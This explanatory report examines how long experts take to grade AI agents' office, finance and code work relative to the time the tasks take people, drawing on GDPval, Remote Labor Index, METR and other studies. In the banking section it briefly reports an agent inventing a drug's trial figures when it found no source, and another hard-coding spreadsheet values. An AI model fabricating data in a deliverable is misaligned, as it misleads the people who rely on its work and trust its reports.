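# How long experts take to grade long AI agent work, compared with the time the work itself takes

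## What does the ratio of review time to task time measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet program or a command line. Agents now attempt work that would take a skilled person hours or days, and they usually finish far sooner. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of audit workpapers, median agent runs lasted seven to twelve minutes on tasks that would take an auditor an estimated two to twelve hours.

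Someone qualified still has to judge the result. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed teams with agents in use or in pilot, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, count the cost of expert graders among the main bottlenecks in testing language models. At OpenAI, Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a small team whose coding agent wrote an entire product, about a million lines in five months. As the code came faster, the team's bottleneck became the human capacity to check it, and the engineers ended up pushing almost all review onto other agents. (An AI system that grades outputs in place of a human expert is a model judge.)

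Suppose each task would take a person eight hours, each review takes two, and an expert has 40 hours a week for grading. The expert can judge 20 outputs a week, whether the agents produce 20 or 2,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that running more coding agents produces more patches but doesn't increase the capacity to review them.

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the finished output. The deliverable is that output, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a code change, and the trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results. Task time, H, is the time a qualified human needs to do the task without AI. Review time, R, is the time a qualified human spends judging one episode's output. The review-to-task ratio is R/H. For the expert above, it is 2/8, or 0.25, so judging the output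 takes a quarter as long as doing the task.

The inverse of the ratio limits how much an agent can speed up work that an expert checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, considers a task that takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, the worker spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting for a draft and V minutes checking it, so the work can go at most H/(P + L + V) times faster. If specifying and waiting take no time, the limit is H/V, which is four at a ratio of 0.25. A better agent does not raise this limit if checking takes just as long. Above a ratio of one, an employer who checks everything would do better to have the expert do the task. Researchers might still pay for such reviews because they need the grades.

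### Verdict, diagnosis and repair

People use the word "review" for jobs of quite different lengths. The shortest is giving a verdict. A grader may accept or reject a deliverable, score it against a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted), or say which of two deliverables for the same task is better (a pairwise comparison). METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of open-source software to accept 296 AI-written code changes or request revisions, and to give the main reason when they turned one down. A grader who wants only a verdict can stop at the first fatal flaw. A verdict also requires no minimum amount of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that clicking "approve" takes far less work than reading every changed branch and running the tests, though both are recorded as the same decision. One check on verdicts is inter-rater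 agreement, or how often independent graders reach the same verdict on the same output.

Diagnosis, which means finding every error, has no obvious end point. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a defect that is present. If κ is five minutes, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. The model is an assumption borrowed from search theory, not a measurement of graders. If it is roughly right, the review time for a diagnosis depends on how sure the reviewer wants to be. Review time also depends on the reviewer's tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people looked for mistakes in a computer-using agent's work. A redesigned display cut the time they spent finding errors and raised their confidence,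 but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

Repair time is the time a person needs to make the output usable after reviewing it. METR (2025) examined 15 code changes that an agent had submitted to two large open-source projects and judged none of them ready to merge. Its researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, or 26 minutes if the change already passed the project's tests. The tasks had originally taken people 1.3 hours on average, so repair would take about 0.54 of the original time overall and a third of it for changes that passed the tests. These are not review-to-task ratios, because they measure time spent fixing the work rather than judging it. METR also calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

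This confusion is easy to make because the labels vary. The "review tasks" in *FinancialAuditBench* require a model to find and correct the errors in a completed workpaper, so they combine diagnosis and repair. Its estimates of auditors' time, however, exclude both senior review and corrective rework. R, as defined above, covers verdicts and diagnosis but not repair.

### The choice of denominator

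Dividing review time by the agent's running time, which is easy to log, gives a ratio that depends on the agent's speed. If an agent spends ten minutes on a task that takes a person five hours, and the review takes half an hour, the ratio is 3.0 against the agent's time and 0.10 against human task time. A faster chip that halves the run would double the first ratio without changing the reviewer's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact running times for a similar reason, because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the way the agent is set up. Long runs make the ratio misleadingly low. Lopopolo reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep, and dividing by those hours would make almost any review look short.

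The time the original author took is a better candidate, and it is sometimes recorded for code changes. But original authors know their own projects. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave real issues from an internal METR code repository to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the repository's maintainers. On one issue, a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions earned full marks. A four-minute review of that fix would have a ratio of 0.8 against the maintainer's time and 0.05 against the contractor's.

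Human task time depends on who does the task, since "a qualified human" could be a project's maintainer or a newcomer. But like review time, it measures hours of skilled labour, and it doesn't change when the hardware does. The ratio is easiest to interpret when the reviewer knows about as much about the surrounding work as the person doing the task. Dividing a maintainer's quick review by a newcomer's slow attempt mixes the time spent judging the work with the time spent learning the project.

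### How researchers obtain the two times

The most careful figures for H come from timing people as they do the tasks. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports about four timed attempts for a typical task. METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Of 558 attempts in the two suites of longer tasks, 286 succeeded. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work makes tasks look longer, and METR thinks its durations probably overstate the time an expert would need.

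The ratio also depends on the type of average used. METR (2026) says that using arithmetic means instead of geometric means would raise its human times by about 25%. Dividing an arithmetic mean of review times by a geometric mean of task times will therefore give a ratio about 25% higher than using the same type of average for both.

Human times for the longest tasks are often estimated rather than measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each merged code change. Such estimates may be too long or too short, and nobody can tell which without some timed cases.

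Software logs give the most reliable review times. For example, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used them in *GDPval* to average the time each expert took when first grading a task. But the times depend on what the log counts as reviewing. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a study at Meta, most research on code review records the time from when a change is published to when it is merged or abandoned. That includes nights, meetings and other people's delays, so it can greatly overstate R. Counting only the minutes a change is open on screen excludes most of that extra time, but misses thinking and testing done elsewhere. More recently, METR (2026) found that its records of time spent on each task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

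Self-reported times are easier to collect than measured ones, but they can be far too high or too low. *Defying the Odds* (2024) compared reported and measured time per file for 35 people reviewing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Ten people reported times at least 250% above the measured time, and sixteen reported times below it.

METR asked its maintainers to record two such numbers on a form, the time the review took and the time they would need to write the change properly from scratch. The second is harder to estimate because they never did that work. In a survey report from May, METR (2026) warns against trusting such estimates, noting that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. If part of that error came from overestimating how long the work would take without AI, self-reported H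 will tend to be too long and R/H too small.

When graders are told not to spend more than a set number of minutes, that cap partly determines the measured review time, R. Graders who needed longer stop at the limit, so R is lower than the time a full judgement would take. Caps also affect the task time, H. In one set of research-engineering tasks that Kwa and colleagues use, participants had eight hours each and were told to score as high as they could. The task time of eight hours is the time they were allowed, and doesn't show when a person would have considered the work finished.

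Reading is the least visible source of disagreement. A grader has to understand the brief and perhaps a folder of source files before judging the work, and a person doing the task has to read them too. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. For their shortest tasks, which last seconds, they started the timer only after people had read the general instructions.

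Repeated grading has a similar effect on review time. If a grader needs 40 minutes to read the material for a five-hour task and 20 minutes to judge each deliverable, the first review takes an hour, a ratio of 0.20. Over four deliverables for the same task, the average review takes 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.10, even though the grader examines each one just as closely.

### Averaging over many tasks

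Once there are several tasks, a single ratio can come from either of two calculations, and they can differ by a factor of two or more. Take three invented tasks:

| Task time (H) | Review time (R) | R/H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.50 |
| 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.30 |
| 30 hours | 3 hours | 0.10 |

The mean of the ratios is (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10)/3 = 0.30. The ratio of the means is the average review time (1.67 hours) divided by the average task time (12 hours), which is 0.14.

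Both calculations are correct. The mean of the ratios counts every task equally, while the ratio of the means weights each task's ratio by its share of the total task hours, so the 30-hour task gets 30/36 of the weight. Lijo shows that in studies of AI assistance, the two calculations can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the tool helps. In one constructed case, the mean of the ratios shows people taking 20.9% longer with AI, while the ratio of the means shows them taking 10.4% less time.

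The ratio of the means is better for budgeting review time. In the example, five hours of reviewing covered 36 hours' worth of work, so 50 hours would cover 360 hours of the same mix of tasks. The mean of the ratios is more useful for estimating how long a review takes, relative to its task, for a task picked at random.

From published averages, a reader can compute only the ratio of the means, and only if both averages cover the same tasks. Computing the mean of the ratios requires R and H for each task. The difference matters when someone applies an average to a single task. A planner using 0.14 would set aside about eight minutes to review the one-hour task, but that review took thirty minutes. Using 0.30, the planner would set aside nine hours to review the 30-hour task, but that review took three hours.

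## How long do professionals take to grade office and design work done by AI agents?

The best-documented ratio of grading time to task time for office work comes from GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI released in September 2025. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a model's work on tasks that take a professional an average of 404 minutes, a ratio of 0.27. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects from October 2025, gives a ratio below 0.01. Both ratios measure the time graders took to reach a verdict, and both sets of graders could compare the model's work with a finished human version.

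### Two hours of grading for a seven-hour task

The full GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts graded a subset of 220, five per occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck, design file or video.

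The graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they ranked, giving detailed reasons. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To score one model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables for each task and had three people grade each one. They put the average comparison at over an hour, so nine separate comparisons would take more than nine hours, while the average task takes a person 6.7 hours (404 minutes). Ranking several deliverables in one sitting would reduce the total. Still, grading a whole benchmark may take longer than doing the tasks, even though a single review takes only 0.27 times as long as the task.

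The logged 109 minutes cover only each grader's first session with a question, and later sessions should go faster. That is the right figure for someone who checks one deliverable and moves on, but it is probably too high for a laboratory that has the same people grade many models on the same tasks.

A sitting could also cover more than one model's work. If a grader ranked the human deliverable against those of two models, 109 minutes would be about 55 minutes per model deliverable, and the ratio would fall to 0.13. Writing out the reasons also takes time, and a manager checking a report wouldn't normally do it. On the other hand, the graders only had to say which deliverable was better, not find every mistake, and the human version showed them what a good answer looked like. Someone checking an agent's work on the job usually has no such answer to compare it with, and may need longer.

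The task times are less certain. The professionals who submitted the tasks reported how long the work takes in practice, and other experts in the occupation checked the figures and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the times could still be too high or too low. Their paper also contains a second set of numbers. A table describing the same 220 tasks lists a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5, and the paper doesn't explain why this mean is so much higher than 6.7 hours. The choice changes the ratio considerably:

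| Task time used | Minutes | Ratio for a 109-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the analysis of time savings | 404 | 0.27 |
| Mean in the table of task statistics | 569 | 0.19 |
| Median in the table of task statistics | 300 | 0.36 |

The last row divides a mean by a median, so it describes a typical task only if review time hardly varies from task to task. Review time probably does vary, because the tasks take anywhere from half an hour to 100 hours. A 109-minute review would be more than three times as long as the shortest task and about 2% as long as the longest.

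### The success rate at which checking saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to ask when an expert would save time by trying a model first. In one scenario, the expert runs the model once and reviews the result. If it is good enough, the expert uses it, and if not, the expert does the whole task by hand. Let M be the model's running time and w its win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable to the human one. The expected time is

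T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

The expert always spends time on the run and the review, and spends time on the task itself with probability 1 − w. Trying the model saves time when T is less than H. Rearranging gives M + R < wH, or

w > (M + R)/H.

The published speeds imply running times of about one to five minutes, so the model's running time (M) has little effect on the win rate it needs to save the expert time. That threshold is close to R/H, the time the expert takes to review the output divided by the time the expert would take to do the task. With GDPval's averages, the model has to win at least 27% of the time.

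The published results fit this threshold. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so the expert would redo 87.5% of the tasks, which takes 353.5 minutes on average. Adding 109 minutes of review and about one minute of running time gives 464 minutes. Dividing 404 by 464 gives 0.87, so the expert would work more slowly with GPT-4o than without it. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini won 29.1%, just above the threshold, and its expected time of 398 minutes gives a speed-up of 1.02. The other two models come out as published as well:

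| Model | Win rate | Expected time, one try | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 min | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 min | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 min | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 min | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The last column is for an expert who keeps running the model until it produces something good enough. If each try succeeds with probability w, the expert needs 1/w tries on average, and the expected time is (M + R)/w. This is less than H under the same condition as before, so extra tries magnify the gain or loss but don't move the threshold. With GPT-4o, the expert would review eight deliverables on average to get one good enough, and would take more than twice as long as someone working alone.

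The results for two of these models depend on which task time is right. If the typical task takes 5 hours, the threshold rises to about 37%, and both o4-mini and o3 would slow the expert down. If the mean of 9.49 hours is right, the threshold falls to about 20%.

The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. A deliverable that loses to an expert's work may still be usable. When other experts classified GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and the rest as acceptable or better than the human version. An expert who rejects a draft has already read the brief and can repair the draft instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues add that later tries should go better than the formula assumes, because the expert can adjust the instructions after seeing what went wrong.

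The formula also underestimates the time spent redoing work, because GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer, so the expert redoes long tasks more often than short ones. In an invented example, one task takes an hour and the model wins 60% of the time, and another takes 13 hours and the model wins 20% of the time. The averages are 7 hours and 40%, so the formula predicts 0.6 × 7, or 4.2 hours of redoing per task. The real average is (0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 13)/2, or 5.4 hours. With a review of 1.8 hours, the formula predicts that trying the model saves an hour per task, but it actually adds 12 minutes. The published speed-ups use averages in this way, so they probably overstate the savings somewhat.

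The calculation also leaves out the damage from bad work that reviewers miss. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning they would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. If a quick review misses one of these, the harm could far outweigh the time saved.

The win rates are from September 2025 and are now out of date. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. But the formula still works for newer models. If a model took as long to run as GPT-5 and its work took as long to review, winning half of its comparisons would make the expert 1.28 times as fast. Winning three quarters would make the expert 1.88 times as fast, and winning all of them 3.6 times, which is close to the maximum, H/R.

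### Eleven minutes for a 29-hour project

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, video and audio. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The people who did the projects reported how long each one took, and the mean was 28.9 hours and the median 11.5. Many of the projects were up to several years old, so some of these times may be from memory.

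Graders read the brief, looked at the human deliverable and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They also wrote a justification. The researchers asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on each of these judgements, and at most 30 when comparing two agents' deliverables with each other. A few graders went over, but the averages were well below the limits, at 11.4 and 17.4 minutes. The ratios are tiny whichever figures one uses:

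| Review | Time | Ratio to the mean project (28.9 hours) | Ratio to the median project (11.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent against human, average | 11.4 min | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Agent against human, time cap | 20 min | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Two agents, average | 17.4 min | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Two agents, time cap | 30 min | 0.017 | 0.043 |

The first of these ratios, 0.007, is about a fortieth of GDPval's 0.27. Two or three people graded each project so the researchers could take a majority vote. The total grading time for each comparison of an agent's work with a human's is therefore 23 to 34 minutes, still no more than 2% of the mean project time.

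The time caps probably explain only a little of this, because most graders finished before the limit, although a limit can also hurry people who never reach it. Another reason, according to Mazeika and colleagues, is that the agents' work often had glaring errors. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. The graders also had instructions to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the deliverable unusable.

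The best agent, Manus, completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, so nearly all of these reviews ended in rejection. Even if approving a good deliverable took a full hour, approvals would contribute only a minute and a half to the average. The 11.4-minute average therefore measures how long it takes to reject bad work and contains almost no information about how long it takes to approve good work.

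The 2.5% dates from October 2025 and, like GDPval's win rates, shouldn't be used as the success rate of current agents. If newer agents do better, the review times are out of date as well, since Mazeika and colleagues expect each evaluation to take longer as deliverables become more complex and come closer to meeting the brief.

The Remote Labor Index also helped keep reviews short by leaving out work that nobody can evaluate straight away, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that is hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end software. The researchers built a viewer that opened dozens of file formats, so graders didn't have to install and learn design programs. The graders were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, whereas GDPval's all worked in the relevant occupation.

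By the break-even formula, even an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time would save a client time overall, because R/H is only about 0.7% for a review of 11.4 minutes and a project of 28.9 hours. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were smaller than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. If hours are proportional to value, the client would save about 21 minutes per project and spend about 11 minutes checking. This estimate leaves out the time spent waiting for the agent. It also assumes that the client could reject bad work as fast as the graders, who had a finished human version to compare it with. A client hoping to avoid paying for that version wouldn't have one.

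GDPval's reviews may have taken longer partly because better work takes longer to judge. Its best model won or tied almost half of its comparisons, so many of the judgments must have been close. But GDPval's graders also wrote detailed reasons, sometimes ranked several deliverables, and weren't told to stop at the first serious flaw. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the gap in review time comes from the quality of the work.

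### Tasks in banking, finance and healthcare

Several benchmarks from 2026 focus on one or two fields, such as investment banking or healthcare. They report how long the work takes a person, but their descriptions of grading don't include human review times, so nobody can calculate the ratio of grading time to work time from them.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as building a merger model in Excel or preparing a pitch deck. Bankers completed every task, taking 5 hours on average and up to 21. A model judge does the routine grading, using rubrics with an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria.

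To test the model judge, two bankers graded agents' work on 13 of the tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. They graded 1,356 criteria, or about 104 per task. Lau and colleagues don't report how long this took. If each criterion took 30 seconds, a banker would need 52 minutes per task, and the ratio of grading time to task time would be 0.17 for a 5-hour task. At one minute per criterion the ratio would be 0.35, and at three minutes grading would take slightly longer than the task.

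No single number of seconds would fit every criterion. In a later study of model judges, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two bankers judge 2,464 criteria across 24 of the BankerToolBench tasks. The largest group of criteria, 21% of the total, requires the grader to recompute a figure from its inputs and compare the result with the deliverable. Another 13% only require checking that the right sections, files and columns are there, which might take a few seconds each. The study's description of the grading also gives no hours, but the researchers chose 24 tasks because that was the largest sample their annotation budget allowed, which suggests that the grading was a substantial job.

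The errors in these deliverables are also harder to spot than those in an eight-second video. In one merger model, an agent running GPT-5.4 did all the calculations in a separate script and wrote fixed numbers into the spreadsheet, so nothing would have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price. In another task, the agent looked for a source for a drug's trial results, found none and made up specific figures. Lau and colleagues write that experts would catch errors like these only through meticulous review. This is consistent with the Remote Labor Index's forecast that reviews will take longer as obvious failures disappear.

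The tasks are much longer in *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 private equity and investment banking assignments that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. An agent receives a short request and a folder of about 19 files, some of which contradict each other. Graders apply an average of 84 criteria to the deliverable and to evidence of the steps behind it. Hahn and colleagues describe how they built the tasks but don't say there whether they timed people or estimated the hours. They give no time for grading.

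The time people would need to grade their experiment depends heavily on the missing number. They tested 22 model configurations, each with ten attempts at every task, for a total of 4,620 attempts. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, each review would have taken 7.3 hours and the whole experiment almost 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person. At the Remote Labor Index's ratio of 0.007, each review would have taken about 11 minutes, and one person could have finished in about five months.

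Neither ratio is likely to carry over unchanged. GDPval tasks have fewer than two reference files on average, so graders could read everything fairly quickly. DeepFinance has ten times as many files per deliverable, and agents typically make mistakes in how they use them. They often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, such as working out a debt limit from the wrong earnings figure. To catch that error, a reviewer has to check where the earnings figure came from. In one acquisition task, changing the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Every attempt by the leading models missed this, and nothing in the finished deliverable would point a reviewer to the missed saving.

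Healthcare and finance professionals wrote the 130 tasks in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). Estimated task times average 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 in finance. These estimates are rougher than GDPval's. The creator of each healthcare task picked one of eight time ranges, from 1–2 hours to more than 40, and Finley and colleagues averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 40. The median healthcare task falls in the 5–10 hour range, well below the mean. A model grades every attempt, so there is no human review time for the benchmark's scores.

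One of the finance tasks shows why grading with a rubric may take much less time than reviewing the same work in an office. A colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. In one of the folder's 13 files, a screenshot from a financial data terminal gives a share price in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The agent has to write a short memo listing any problems. A grader with the rubric already knows about the pricing error and only has to check whether the memo mentions it. A manager who receives a memo saying that the reports are fine would have to check the prices in the files.

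## How long does it take to review code written by AI agents?

No published study seems to give a ratio of review time to task time for code written by agents. METR collected both numbers for a study it published in March 2026, but it has released neither. It has published repair times from an earlier study. Other researchers have published a review time without a matching task time, and many records of how long changes waited before someone merged them (accepted them into the project).

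### The times METR recorded

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. It scores an agent's fix by running tests, but a fix can pass them without being good enough for the project to accept. To find out how often that happens, METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 by the people who had originally fixed the issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated a review highly.

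The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for noise in their decisions, because they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. After the same adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected changes didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. It was the newest model in the study, so the merge rates are weak evidence about current agents.

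The maintainers' forms include two times, one for reviewing a change and one for writing it properly from scratch. Together they would give R/H almost exactly as defined above, and both come from someone who knows the project. This would be the most direct measurement of the ratio in software, and with 343 reviews, the mean of the ratios could also be compared with the ratio of the means. But METR's write-up summarises neither time, and neither seems to have appeared since in a later paper or a public dataset. For the task times in its own analysis, METR used estimates that came with the benchmark instead of the maintainers' answers.

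If the figures are published, they will need careful interpretation because the maintainers reported the times themselves. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have slowed them down, but they were also told to overlook missing tests, which would have saved time. They also saw the same issues repeatedly, with 343 reviews of changes for 95 issues, or about 3.6 per issue. Later reviews probably went faster because the maintainer already understood the problem. METR found no sign that repeated exposure changed the verdicts, but its write-up has no similar check for speed.

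The size of the fixes gives a rough lower limit on review time. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knows the code. According to Epoch AI, they put 39% of the fixes at under 15 minutes and 52% at 15 minutes to an hour. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline of at most 200 lines an hour, and at that speed 17 lines take about five minutes to review. The ratio of review time to writing time would then be 0.17 for a fix that takes half an hour to write and 0.34 for one that takes 15 minutes. Real reviews probably took longer, because the maintainers also had to understand the issue and write feedback, so a ratio above GDPval's 0.27 would not be surprising for fixes this small.

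### Forty-two minutes of repair

The repair times come from an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025. It used 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from Hypothesis, a testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the same issues, and 38% of its attempts passed the original authors' tests.

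Researchers at METR examined 15 of the agent's changes, one per issue, chosen at random from its attempts. They looked for five kinds of fault: core functions that didn't work, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors, and other code quality problems. Every change had at least three of the five. Even those that passed the original authors' tests lacked adequate tests of their own.

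The average repair time of 26 minutes for changes that passed the tests is based on only four changes. The overall average of 42 minutes across 15 changes gives a total of 630 minutes. The four that passed account for 104 of those minutes, which leaves about 48 minutes for each of the 11 that failed.

| Agent's changes | Number | Average repair | Repair time / original time | Longest review that still saves time |
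|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 min | 0.33 | 52 min |
| Failed the tests | 11 | 48 min | 0.61 | 30 min |
| All | 15 | 42 min | 0.54 | 36 min |

The 0.33 is the ratio of repair time to task time, although it would also be a plausible size for a review-to-task ratio. The 26 minutes cover work such as writing missing tests and documentation, but not the reading needed to notice that they were missing. METR doesn't report how long that reading took.

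Repair times limit how long a review can take before the agent stops saving time. Reviewing and repairing a change saves time only if together they take less than the 78 minutes (1.3 hours) needed to write it by hand. If a change needs 26 minutes of repair, the review can take up to 52 minutes, a ratio of review time to task time of 0.67. The last column of the table gives this limit for each group, assuming a task time of 78 minutes for all of them and ignoring the time spent instructing the agent.

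The changes in this study were also far larger than those in the 2026 one. METR gives an average of over 500 changed lines, about 30 times the 17 in its later sample. At 200 lines an hour, a careful line-by-line review of 500 lines could take two and a half hours, about 1.9 times as long as the changes took to write.

Probably no one reviews this kind of code that slowly. The authors wrote about 385 lines an hour, which suggests that much of the code was repetitive. One stdlib function that METR prints in full comes with 26 test cases, many of which repeat the same two lines with different inputs. A reviewer who has read the first few can skim the rest. Line counts don't predict review time well when one change is full of near-copies and another alters 17 lines in the middle of a numerical algorithm.

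### Sixty-eight minutes to compare two programs

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* reports how long experts spent reviewing code that agents had written, though the task was unusual. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs built an assistant that examines another AI agent, then writes a plan for testing it and a program that carries out the plan. Three experts, each with at least three years' experience in machine learning or AI engineering, compared this output with that of an ordinary coding assistant, without knowing which system had produced which. They judged 40 cases each and took 68 minutes per case on average, for a combined 136 hours.

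Zhou and colleagues don't say how long a person would need to write such a plan and program, so there is no task time to divide the review time by. They give only the systems' running times, about four minutes for the new assistant and ten for the ordinary one when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an engineer would need eight hours for the job, the ratio of 68 minutes of review to task time would be 0.14, and if the job would take two hours, it would be 0.57. Each case contained two deliverables, so the review time per deliverable was 34 minutes, which would halve both ratios.

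The instructions probably influenced the experts' average of 68 minutes. The suggested times were 15 to 20 minutes for studying the agent under test and 20 to 30 minutes for each plan and its program, for a total of 55 to 80 minutes. The midpoint of that range is 67.5 minutes, almost exactly the experts' average. The researchers may have had a good idea of how long the work takes, or the experts may have paced themselves to fit the suggested times. The study doesn't say whether someone timed the experts or they reported their own times.

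The experts can't have read everything closely. When the researchers gave both systems a generic request, the new assistant's programs averaged 289 lines and the ordinary assistant's averaged 1,902. Reading 2,191 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 11 hours, but the instructions allowed at most one hour for both programs and both plans. Skimming may have been enough, because the experts only had to say which deliverable was better, not find every bug, and the criteria favoured shorter code when two programs did the same job. The experts agreed with each other on 97% of judgements. Someone who had to approve the longer program for use would need much more time.

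### Waiting and reading in working teams

Companies have far more data on code review than any experiment does, but nearly all of it measures elapsed time, which includes waiting as well as reading.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that changes by OpenAI's coding agent Codex "cut review time by 10 times". Accepted Codex changes closed after a median of 18 minutes, against 3.9 hours for human ones. The label "review time" is misleading, because both figures measure the time from opening a change to closing it. A reviewer might have spent 15 of those 18 minutes reading, or only 30 seconds before merging the change. The paper warns that it can't establish whether the changes received meaningful scrutiny.

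The interval can even include time spent writing the code. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, the clock started when someone opened a change, which could be before it was ready for review. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict the time to merge using only information available when the author submitted the change. The predictions were off by 24 hours on average and explained only 12% of the variation. The study attributes this to factors such as the reviewer's queue, automatic checks, colleagues' availability and release dates, which have little to do with how much reading a change requires.

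Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer, which isn't surprising given all this noise. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than human ones in every quarter it covered, but *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort* found that agents' changes took slightly longer at the median.

Agent-written changes may merge faster because fewer people look at them, and an average time that includes changes nobody read doesn't show how long a review takes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes spent less time in review than human changes, but 50.2% of them received no review comments, against 37.9% of human changes. The author of the change was the only person involved in the review for 40.1% of agents' changes and 21.5% of human ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking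 For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents did all the reviewing for many of the rest, and people took part in reviewing only 5,350 changes (16% of the total). Some maintainers may have read changes without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by people is probably higher.

The most careful company study suggests instead that AI-written code takes longer to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company through 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer. After that, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes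 by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments.

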